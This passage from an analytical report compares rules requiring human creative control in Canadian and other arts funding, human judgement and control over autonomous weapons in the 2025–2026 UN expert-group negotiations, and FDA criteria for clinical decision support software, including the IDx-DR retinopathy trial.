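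A Manitoba filmmaker who wants money from both Telefilm and the province, and certification from the CRTC, could therefore have to meet three tests for the same director. The director must hold creative control for the CRTC, be the author of her contribution for Telefilm, and help produce a fully copyrightable work for the province. According to the Cultural Policy Hub, participants at a Canadian industry round table in September 2025 warned that a growing number of guidelines from different sources would cause confusion, and asked for harmonised standards.

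The BFI gives applicants questions to consider about AI but has no assessment criteria specific to it. The questions include whether their use of AI is "supporting, rather than replacing, human creativity" and whether savings from AI allow a more ambitious project or reduce the need for public funding.

The question about savings shows that the aims of cultural funding can conflict. Suppose a producer uses AI to paint an animated film's backgrounds and spends less on artists. The BFI might count the saving in her favour, if she can also show that the technology supports human creativity. In Canada the production could lose a point for the same decision, because layout and background work is one of the functions on the CRTC's list for animation. The two bodies differ because the BFI has a limited amount of lottery money to spread across projects, while the CRTC uses its points to get Canadians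 hired.

Disclosure duties often last beyond the application. The BFI expects to hear about AI that a production introduces later, and Manitoba Film & Music requires disclosure in the final report. Telefilm plans to question applicants when they apply and when they finish, and to publish combined figures on AI use. Such figures would help funders learn which jobs AI is changing. But disclosure alone doesn't show that a person had creative control, since a producer can truthfully report that AI wrote the script.

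Artadia has the strictest rules on the artwork itself. Artists may use AI for research, technical help and "experimental & hybrid approaches". They may not use it to "create the primary visual or written content of the work", or submit generated images with minimal changes as final artwork. Artadia can ask how an artist made a piece, and disqualifies anyone who cannot give "satisfactory evidence of a human-led creation process".

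Yet the same document requires disclosure when AI is "a primary contributor to the final work product" or produced most of its content. An artist who makes that disclosure seems to admit to something Artadia forbids. The clause may mainly concern written material or allow for experimental work, but an applicant would have to guess.

### Writing the application

Funders are generally more relaxed about AI in application forms, which are a means of getting money for art, than in the art itself. AI can also help applicants whom the forms disadvantage. The BFI welcomes assistive technology for applicants with disabilities or access requirements, and Leitrim County Council does not ask applicants to declare tools for translation, spelling correction or accessibility.

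Funders commonly worry that AI will make applications too similar. Arts Council England has noticed that AI can produce submissions with similar language, which may obscure what is distinctive about a project. The Museums Association reported that the council therefore advised applicants to make sure they submit a "true, original, and deliverable proposition". The BFI likewise warns that an application resembling many others is less likely to stand out in a competitive fund. These funders leave applicants to decide whether to use AI, at the risk of submitting a weaker application.

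Creative Industries Fund NL emphasizes responsibility. It states that AI models "are not authors or co-authors" of an application, and requires applicants to check the output for errors, bias and invented material. An applicant could apparently let AI draft the whole text and still comply if she uses it responsibly, discloses it and answers for every claim.

Leitrim County Council wants more of the applicant's own voice, but its rules are hard to reconcile. Applicants must declare if they use AI for "drafting significant sections of application text", yet the council also prohibits content that has been "substantially generated, drafted, or rewritten by AI or another person". A narrow range of drafting may be significant but not substantial, but an artist would have no reliable way to identify it.

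Because Leitrim's rule includes the words "or another person", a professional grant writer can breach it just as a chatbot can. The rule therefore does more than protect human work. The council wants an application to reflect the artist's own ideas, practice and plans, and a hired writer can also prevent that.

### Assessing the application

Funders that tolerate applicants' use of AI tend not to use it themselves to judge merit. Arts Council England told applicants that its staff assess bids and make the decisions without AI. At Artadia, a panel of arts professionals chooses the winners, and no software may screen, rank, filter or recommend applications.

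Creative Industries Fund NL gives the fullest reasons for its rule, which bars outside advisers from using generative AI at all when they assess applications. Entering an application into such a system would breach their duty of confidentiality, because the system could store or reuse it. Dutch administrative law also requires the fund to make sure that its advisers have worked carefully, and it often could not tell how far AI had influenced their advice. The fund classifies this use as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act and says it cannot currently carry out the necessary risk assessment. It is also concerned about biased and fabricated output.

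The first of these reasons might weaken if the fund had a secure system that kept no data. AI's influence would still be hard to trace, which matters to an artist who wants to know why her application failed. The funders' different treatment of applicants and assessors is also defensible, because an applicant who relies on a poor draft mostly harms her own chances, while an assessor who relies on a poor summary harms someone else's.

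Artadia requires human jurors partly because it holds that judging artistic merit takes cultural competency and lived experience, and that AI can amplify bias over race, gender or artistic style. Human jurors have biases too, so requiring them does not by itself make a selection fair, but it lets the funder choose a varied panel.

Many funders allow AI in administration. Arts Council England may use it to check information and sort data, the BFI may use it for very basic eligibility checks, and Leitrim County Council may use it to detect AI. An eligibility check can end an application before any assessor reads it, and a detector's false alarm could start an investigation that leads to exclusion. Applicants excluded at these stages benefit less from a promise that people make the funding decisions.

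### Job titles without the job

A sceptic could say that Canada's points system rewards credits rather than creative work. A company could hire a Canadian director, let software make her choices and still collect two points.

The CRTC has some defences against this. It can demand audited statements, affidavits and other legal documents. It also looks beyond people's titles to their actual roles. To decide who the lead performers are, for instance, it considers billing, screen time and pay, and it will not accept Canadians in minor roles as a substitute. Foreign producers who receive a courtesy credit must generally limit their time on set to 25 per cent of principal photography and attend only as observers.

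But the CRTC designed these checks to catch foreigners doing a Canadian's job. Software has no billing or pay to compare, and it doesn't have to be on set. To find out whether a director made the creative decisions, the CRTC would probably need records of the process, such as her notes, her instructions to the system and the versions she rejected. Artadia's power to ask how an artist made a work is closer to what is needed, although a small funder may lack the staff to use it often.

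How much it matters that a director has the title but does no work depends on the policy's aim. If she is paid in full, she still has a livelihood and so fills the "warm body" role that Crootof and colleagues describe, but she contributes nothing to a Canadian telling of the story. The CRTC aims both to support livelihoods and to have Canadian stories told, so it has reason to check the person's work as well as her contract. Telefilm addresses the problem directly by requiring talent and judgement, but someone there must still decide how much is "sufficient".

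### Room for AI art

The opposite complaint is that rules like these shut out artists who use AI as their medium. McCarthy Tétrault adds that the CRTC has departed from its traditional neutrality between technologies. The move from hand-drawn to digital animation also affected jobs, but the CRTC did not single that technology out.

Telefilm has an innovation clause, under which new tools and methods should not jeopardise a grant if the applicant follows its other rules. The BFI does not prohibit AI in the projects it supports, and Arts Council England has funded projects involving AI. For *AI Technologies and Emerging Forms of Creative Practice*, Oonagh Murphy searched successful applications to two of the council's grant programmes for 17 terms, such as "chatbot" and "neural networks", and sifted the results by hand. She found 194 projects between April 2019 and March 2025, which received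 a total of £3.988 million, an average of about £20,600.

Visual arts received 32 per cent of the money and dance 18 per cent. About £900,000 went to 88 individuals who wanted to develop their skills with AI. The projects competed under the ordinary criteria, in programmes with success rates of roughly 19 and 30 per cent, and none of the money came from a special AI fund.

The figures show that a funder can support AI art without a separate standard for it. Murphy, who wrote the report with the council's own technology team, counted only successful applications, so the figures don't show whether AI artists succeed as often as other applicants. Her total also includes projects about AI's effects on society, some of which may contain no AI-generated material. The council has since made its position more explicit by recognising Digital Arts as a discipline, which it defines to include "AI and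 generative systems", according to Museums + Heritage.

The complaint has more force against Artadia. A painter who spends two years training a model on only her own canvases, then exhibits the pictures it generates, takes nobody else's work. She chooses the training material, adjusts the model and selects the final pictures herself. But AI creates the primary visual content, so she would have to persuade Artadia that her project is one of the experimental approaches it allows. Arts Council England, which deliberately does not define "art" or "artist", could consider the same project on its merits.

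## What human judgement and control must there be over an autonomous weapon?

Copyright offices and cultural funders look for a person's creative work, but weapons rules require a person for other reasons, and diplomats often give several at once. At the final session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, Panama's delegate gave three reasons for human control in one short speech, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She argued that international humanitarian law requires a great deal of human reasoning, that someone must be legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime, and that states should not cross a "dangerous moral red line".

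Each of these purposes gives the person a different job, and she can do one of them well while failing at another.

### Three purposes and three jobs

To comply with international humanitarian law, someone has to judge an attack's target, its expected civilian harm and the precautions it needs. They can do this before launch, but they need to know what the weapon is likely to do. The purpose of involving a person here is to make the attack comply with the law, so if software could someday apply these rules more reliably than officers do, this purpose alone would favour giving software more of the work.

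Accountability requires an identifiable person who had real authority over the attack and understood enough to be held responsible for it. Investigators must be able to find out what that person knew and ordered, so training, instructions and records matter as well as the person's presence. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, holds that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control". Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine did.

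The moral claim is that only a person should decide to kill a human being, even if a killing chosen by a machine would be lawful and everyone would know who was responsible for it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a valley that she has good reason to believe holds only enemy soldiers. The drone recognises rifles reliably, she understands its limits, and she signed the order. She may well have complied with IHL, and a court would know whom to question. But no person decided that any particular soldier should die, so the moral objection remains.

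People can approve every strike and still have little time for legal judgement. Early in the Gaza war, operators using Israel's Lavender system, which recommended people as targets, reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each one before authorising an attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

### What the December 2025 draft covered

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) developed its text over three years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular weapons. Its December 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in.

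A weapon still counts as autonomous in this sense if a person sets the parameters of its targets. For example, a person may choose the type of radar that a missile searches for. A weapon also counts if a particular attack destroys only equipment.

Sari (2026) lists several existing weapons that can engage without operator input, including the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Harpy, which circles an area looking for radars. The drafters' question was therefore partly how armed forces may use weapons they already own.

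The draft prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Pakistan had explained the difference between judgement and control at the September 2025 session, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21. Judgement means answering the legal questions about an attack, and control means being able to act on the answers by starting the attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. For example, an officer who realises that a weapon is heading for a school bus but cannot recall it has judgement without control.

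Under the draft, states should ensure both through measures that include the following:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they bear on the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and the chain gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They limit such things as the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself.
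- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while it operates.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

A commander can comply with the deactivation measure without a permanent radio link to the weapon. If the weapon destroys itself after an hour, for example, she can comply even though she cannot call it back.

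Under the draft, states "should" take these measures but "must" ensure individual accountability. The draft also recommends understandable controls, training and steps against automation bias. The moral claim gets much less attention. Apart from the reference to ethical considerations, it appears mainly in an old formula from the law of war that leaves people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The draft does not require a person to choose each individual whom a weapon kills.

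### Control through limits set before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting international humanitarian law, told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. People can exercise much of this control before launch.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars in a strip of desert. She sends a group of munitions that search for a type of military radar that civilians don't use. They can operate only within the strip, for at most forty minutes, and make at most four attacks before they destroy themselves. She estimates that each attack has a one-in-twenty chance of killing a civilian. The expected number of civilian deaths is therefore at most 4 × 0.05, or 0.2, which she can weigh against the advantage of destroying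 up to four radars. She has judged all four attacks without knowing which radars the munitions will find.

If there were no limit on the number of attacks and the strip contained twenty objects that the munitions identified as radars, the expected harm would rise to one death, five times what she had weighed. If most of these objects were decoys, the added harm would bring no matching military advantage. The limits on area and time would still cap the total, but only indirectly, because she may not know how many possible targets there are.

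The other limits help keep her assumptions true while the munitions operate. A strip that is empty at noon may have refugees crossing it by three o'clock, so her judgement is less likely to go out of date in a shorter operation. The ban on unsupervised changes of mission prevents the munitions from searching for targets she never considered.

This method works best where conditions change little and few civilians are present. In a crowded street, the limits might have to be so narrow that having a person approve each strike would be simpler. But when threats arrive quickly, there may not be time for that. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. A ship's crew can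 decide when to switch the defences on and what they may shoot at, but probably cannot assess each incoming missile.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgement and control". The chair says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that this requirement is meant to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and that the report specifies how people exercise it.

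Word order was one of the most disputed points of the last session. In the old phrase, "human" naturally described both judgement and control, but in the new one it describes only judgement, so a reader could conclude that control need not be human. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of how states control their armed forces, and that keeping human judgement is what matters. Israel said that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control over a weapon's operation.

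The British argument fits cases where people control a weapon by setting limits on it. If an officer draws a boundary on a map and software keeps the weapon inside it, the software does some of the controlling, but it enforces her decision. That would not be so if software also chose the boundary. Greece accepted the new order because the text under discussion made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that the same text, by letting humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", could make their involvement remote or merely procedural.

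The 한겨레21 article compares the published report with a June 2026 draft and lists clauses missing from the published version. The clauses in the table below were also in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Unpredictable effects | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Clause deleted |
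| Number of engagements | One of the limits that states should set | Deleted |
| Changes of mission | No significant change without human intervention | Deleted |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | Deleted |
| Upgrades to existing weapons | Review of changes that significantly affect targeting | Deleted |

States disagree about what existing law requires, as their argument over the clause on unpredictable effects shows. The United States wanted the clause removed because another clause already required use in accordance with international law. Israel objected that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. These objections conflict, because the clause could not both repeat existing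 law and add to it. Austria was puzzled, since the clause had long been in the text and, in its view, fully reflected existing obligations.

The June draft also included a clause that states should be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation. The December version does not include it. Russia, India and Israel questioned what such terms meant. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. The final report uses none of the four terms. The omission matters most for accountability, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct what a weapon did will struggle to show whose decision went wrong.

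The characterisation also changed, and now covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair explained that whether a system is covered depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon ordered to find tanks is still covered, because it determines which tanks to attack.

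During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that anything weaker than the draft would undo years of progress. Afterwards, it still considered the report enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty.

### Two more years

The countries that belong to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. There was wide support for going further. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The same article reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol, a new treaty attached to the convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged the conference to move towards a binding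 instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

The conference did not agree to start formal negotiations. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, it gave countries two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the expert group is to recommend whether the text should have legal force. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision that almost everyone else supports.

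For now, a commander's duties come from existing IHL, any other treaties that bind her country and its own military policy.

### Why the United States prefers "judgement"

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also requires realistic testing and legal review. The Lieber Institute article interprets the policy to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system's functions when necessary.

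That sounds much like control, but the United States opposes using the word in an international text. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of "human control". Its delegates argue that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard could put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that people remain accountable anyway. They also say the appropriate level of human involvement varies. A system defending against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition circling over a city.

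The preference makes sense if the only purpose is compliance with IHL, because its rules on attack largely concern what a commander reasonably judged. It makes less sense for accountability, because a commander can judge an attack carefully and in good faith yet have no means of stopping it when the facts change. "Care" might cover some of this, but requiring the ability to stop the weapon would be clearer.

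### Existing law or new rules

Russia agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law. But it told states in September that each should choose its own forms and methods of control, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons for reducing harm. ThePrint reported that the United States also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient.

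Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but read out its conditions beforehand. It insisted that "must" in the report reflects existing obligations and binds each state only as far as that state's own commitments go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains detailed rules on precautions in attack and on legal reviews of new weapons, so a commander from another country might have more duties under the same sentence of the report. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

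Austria takes the opposite view. Its delegate said that humans "must always remain in control" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The delegate also warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria wanted negotiations in November because it did not expect another round of discussion to settle questions that were still open after three years.

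China supports "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, and favours a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China would prohibit a weapon only if it meets all five of these criteria: it is lethal, it allows no human intervention, nobody can terminate its operation, its effects are indiscriminate and it evolves beyond human control. A lethal, indiscriminate weapon that someone could shut down would therefore fall outside this ban, although existing IHL would still forbid its use.

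Stop Killer Robots uses the same phrase to mean something much more demanding. It considers a user's understanding of how a weapon works a key part of meaningful human control, and wants the measures in the draft to become binding. In March 2026, more than seventy states supported a binding standard of this general kind, using either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Meaningful human control", the older term, has helped build a coalition, partly because governments can support it before they agree on what it means. Philosophers have made it more precise by asking whether a system responds to human reasons, but negotiators have not adopted their definition.

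The ICRC regards all the draft's measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details vary. Canada does not consider them existing obligations or think they must all apply together. The ICRC also wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house can become a lawful target because soldiers are using it, but it becomes civilian again if they leave before the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact.

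### The dignity objection

Stop Killer Robots (2025) wants rules that "reject the automation of killing". Its objection is that software matches a person to a profile without understanding what a life is worth, and so treats her as an object to clear away. On this view, automated killing would be wrong even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

One difficulty with the objection is that soldiers using many ordinary weapons don't consider their victims individually either. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the shell can't understand anything. A defender of the objection can answer that the gunner decided to attack the people in that trench, but the commander who sent a drone after riflemen in a valley also decided to attack the people there.

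The two cases differ in how the victims come to die. Chance partly determines where a shell lands and who is standing there, whereas the drone sorts people into those it will kill and those it will spare. Someone who thinks this sorting is a decision about a person's life has reason to reserve it for humans, but those who see it only as a more precise way of aiming will find it no worse than shelling, and may prefer it because it spares more people.

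The strongest practical reply to the objection is that insisting on a human could lead to more deaths. People kill out of panic, hatred and revenge, and there is little dignity in being killed for those reasons. If a machine killed fewer civilians, the families of those it spared would be unlikely to want a person to replace it. But this reply depends on machines performing better than people. 한겨레21 gives the example of software that learns to recognise fighters as people with long, thin objects, and then attacks civilians who are carrying umbrellas or walking with crutches.

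The law already restricts some weapons to protect the soldiers they would be used against, even where civilians face no extra danger. The CCW, for example, bans blinding laser weapons. A moral limit on autonomous killing would therefore have some precedent, though supporters would have to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon is worse for a soldier than being killed by artillery.

A commander's limits on time, area and number cannot satisfy the dignity objection, because the machine still chooses which people to attack. A ban on certain targets comes closer, and the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Under this ban, a ship could keep its automatic defences against missiles and the desert commander could still hunt radars, but she could not send the drone into the valley.

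This line does not match the moral claim exactly, because a tank's crew will die just as surely if software selects the tank rather than the people inside. However, IHL also provides a good argument for a ban on targeting people, since a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target and software may fail to detect this. States could therefore adopt the ban without first agreeing on the moral claim.

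### Does "context-appropriate" rule anything out?

A sceptic could say that a "context-appropriate" standard lets every military approve its own conduct. If each state decides what its own context requires, as Russia proposes, it is hard to see how any state could fail to meet the standard. The same objection applies to the US standard of "appropriate" judgement.

Defenders answer that no single level of control would suit a ship's gun, a munition over a city and a drone hunting submarines. They are right about rules on timing. Requiring a person to approve every shot could leave a ship's crew defenceless against a missile that arrives in seconds, but a rule loose enough for the ship's gun would be far too weak for a munition over a city.

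Some fixed rules could still work. The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature can apply to fast and slow weapons alike, because it concerns what a weapon may attack. A bar on unsupervised changes of mission could too. A state can also require a commander to set a maximum duration, area and number of attacks, but let her choose the amounts. The ICRC reads the draft's measures in roughly this way and points out that they contain no precise thresholds.

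On that reading, the December draft ruled out three kinds of weapon in every context: one that may roam without any boundary, one that can rewrite its own list of targets, and one that nobody can switch off and that never switches itself off. The phrase "context-appropriate" allowed the measures to vary, but they still limited how a state could interpret it.

Other areas of law use open-ended terms without much trouble. Drivers must take reasonable care, which means different speeds in fog and in sunshine, and courts have applied that duty to thousands of accidents, so drivers have a fair idea of what it demands. There is no comparable body of decisions on autonomous weapons. States review their own new weapons, and according to the Lieber Institute article, China and other major powers reveal little about the weapons they are building. Without outside judges to interpret a rule, its text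 has to define more of what it requires.

That makes the September deletions harmful. An investigator could check a limit of four attacks by counting the attacks in the weapon's log. Without such a limit, she would have to ask whether the number of attacks was appropriate, and the people who launched the weapon would be the first to answer.

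## What do medical device regulators expect the clinician to do?

Medical device law aims to ensure safe and effective care. Regulators weigh a product's probable benefit against its possible harm for the patients and uses on its label. Having a clinician check the product's output serves that aim only if it helps patients. Regulators have reason to require the check if it prevents errors, but to leave it out if clinicians tend to overrule correct results.

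In the United States, human review also helps determine whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device at all. If a clinician can check the reasons for a recommendation herself, a company may be able to sell the software without first showing the FDA that it works.

### The four criteria

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it interprets the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Clinical decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

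1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

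The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a sensor's repeated readings form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that works from a radiologist's written report may qualify for the exemption, but software that analyses the scan itself cannot, however well it explains its conclusions.

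The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers, or that replaces or directs a professional's judgement. Software that gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, because the doctor still has to choose.

None of the four criteria sets a minimum level of accuracy. The exemption relies on the clinician to catch mistakes that no regulator has looked for. However, the statute lets the government bring software back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

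### What the clinician must be able to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it;
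- relevant details about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record.

The FDA expects this even from complex or proprietary software. It also warns against information overload and advises developers to start with the facts that matter most to the decision.

A doctor does not have to repeat the software's calculations. But she should be able to notice, for example, that the developers tested it mainly on people much younger than her patient, or that its input did not include an allergy he has just mentioned.

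### Two tools on either side of the line

One example in the guidance is software for patients with kidney failure. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. It also identifies those guidelines, describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and reports any expected information that is missing. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to understand the guidelines. The software therefore meets the fourth criterion, and it is not a device if it also meets the other three.

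Another tool suggests follow-up after a patient's annual mammogram. It also draws on the medical record, including the findings in the latest mammography report, and offers a list of options for a decision that can wait. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA nevertheless classes it as a device, because it fails the fourth criterion in three ways:

- It does not adequately disclose which information it considers from the record or the radiologist's report.
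- It lacks details that would show whether its results apply to other patients, such as how independent the training and test data were and how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- It does not reveal which variables most influenced its recommendations.

Suppose this tool recommends an extra ultrasound for a woman whose mammogram looked normal. Her doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation was based on dense breast tissue, a family history of cancer or a mistake in the record. The doctor can accept or ignore the advice, but has little basis for judging it.

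The mammogram tool could well be the more accurate of the two, but that would not qualify it for the exemption. Its developer can either disclose more or comply with the rules for devices, which may mean giving the FDA evidence that the tool is safe and effective.

### Decisions that cannot wait

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it displays every measurement behind the warning.

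American device law regulates software more when clinicians are short of time, because the developer can no longer count on them to catch the software's mistakes. In the debate on autonomous weapons, by contrast, Singapore cited the speed of incoming missiles as a reason not to require human judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

The FDA judges whether a decision is time-critical by whether the clinician has enough time to think about the basis for the recommendation before she must act. It sets no fixed deadline. A tool that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but an official said at a public briefing in March that not every warning of harm within 24 hours does (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026, transcript). Use in intensive care does not determine the answer either.

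The FDA's reason for this approach is automation bias. Its guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. It adds that urgency increases the bias, because users cannot adequately consider other information. The only research it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can help a doctor avoid errors of commission, because she may realise that the reasons don't fit her patient. It helps much less with errors of omission, because if the software fails to suggest a necessary test, she has no recommendation to review and may never think of the test herself.

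### When the software gives only one answer

Under the FDA's reading of the third criterion, software should offer options rather than a specific diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026 the agency said it no longer intended to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device. The guidance gives examples of tools that qualify for this leeway alongside similar ones that do not.

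| Leeway applies | Leeway does not apply | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time for review |
| Recommending one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection | The kind of data it analyses |
| Proposing a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analysing the image | The kind of data it analyses |
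| Recommending care for chronic low back pain | Recommending care for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |

Without this leeway, a developer would have a reason to add inferior options just to turn a good answer into a list. But the leeway also changes what the clinician has to do. To choose from a list, she has to give at least some thought to how the options differ, whereas a single answer needs only her agreement. Several of the FDA's examples specify that she should review, revise and finalise the output, but she may be able to complete this step with one click if she agrees with it.

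It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. In practice the developer will usually decide, because the FDA does not examine such software before sale. The antibiotic example in the guidance suggests that the FDA will not interpret "only one" very strictly, since doctors can often choose between several reasonable antibiotics.

### An eye test with no clinician reading the result

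The FDA also authorises some devices to work without a clinician interpreting the images or checking the result. In April 2018 it authorised the first such device in any field of medicine, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

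A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the software. If the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either that the patient see an eye care professional or that she be screened again in twelve months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Because the software analyses images, explaining its results could not exempt it from device regulation, so its maker had to show that it worked.

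Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the software's results. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from the results until the data were final.

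The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 patients.

| Software's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again later | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software detected 87.4 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of the others (its specificity). The researchers had deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients, and their statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. The software detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

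The trial does not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85 per cent, the level the researchers were aiming for, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The formal test used a lower threshold of 75 per cent. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from Wisconsin. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

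The FDA limited the use of IDx-DR to conditions much like those of the trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's decision summary, lists the main restrictions:

- It is only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
- It works only with photographs from one model of camera.
- It does not look for other diseases, including glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk.
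- If it cannot produce a result, the clinic must test the patient again or refer her.

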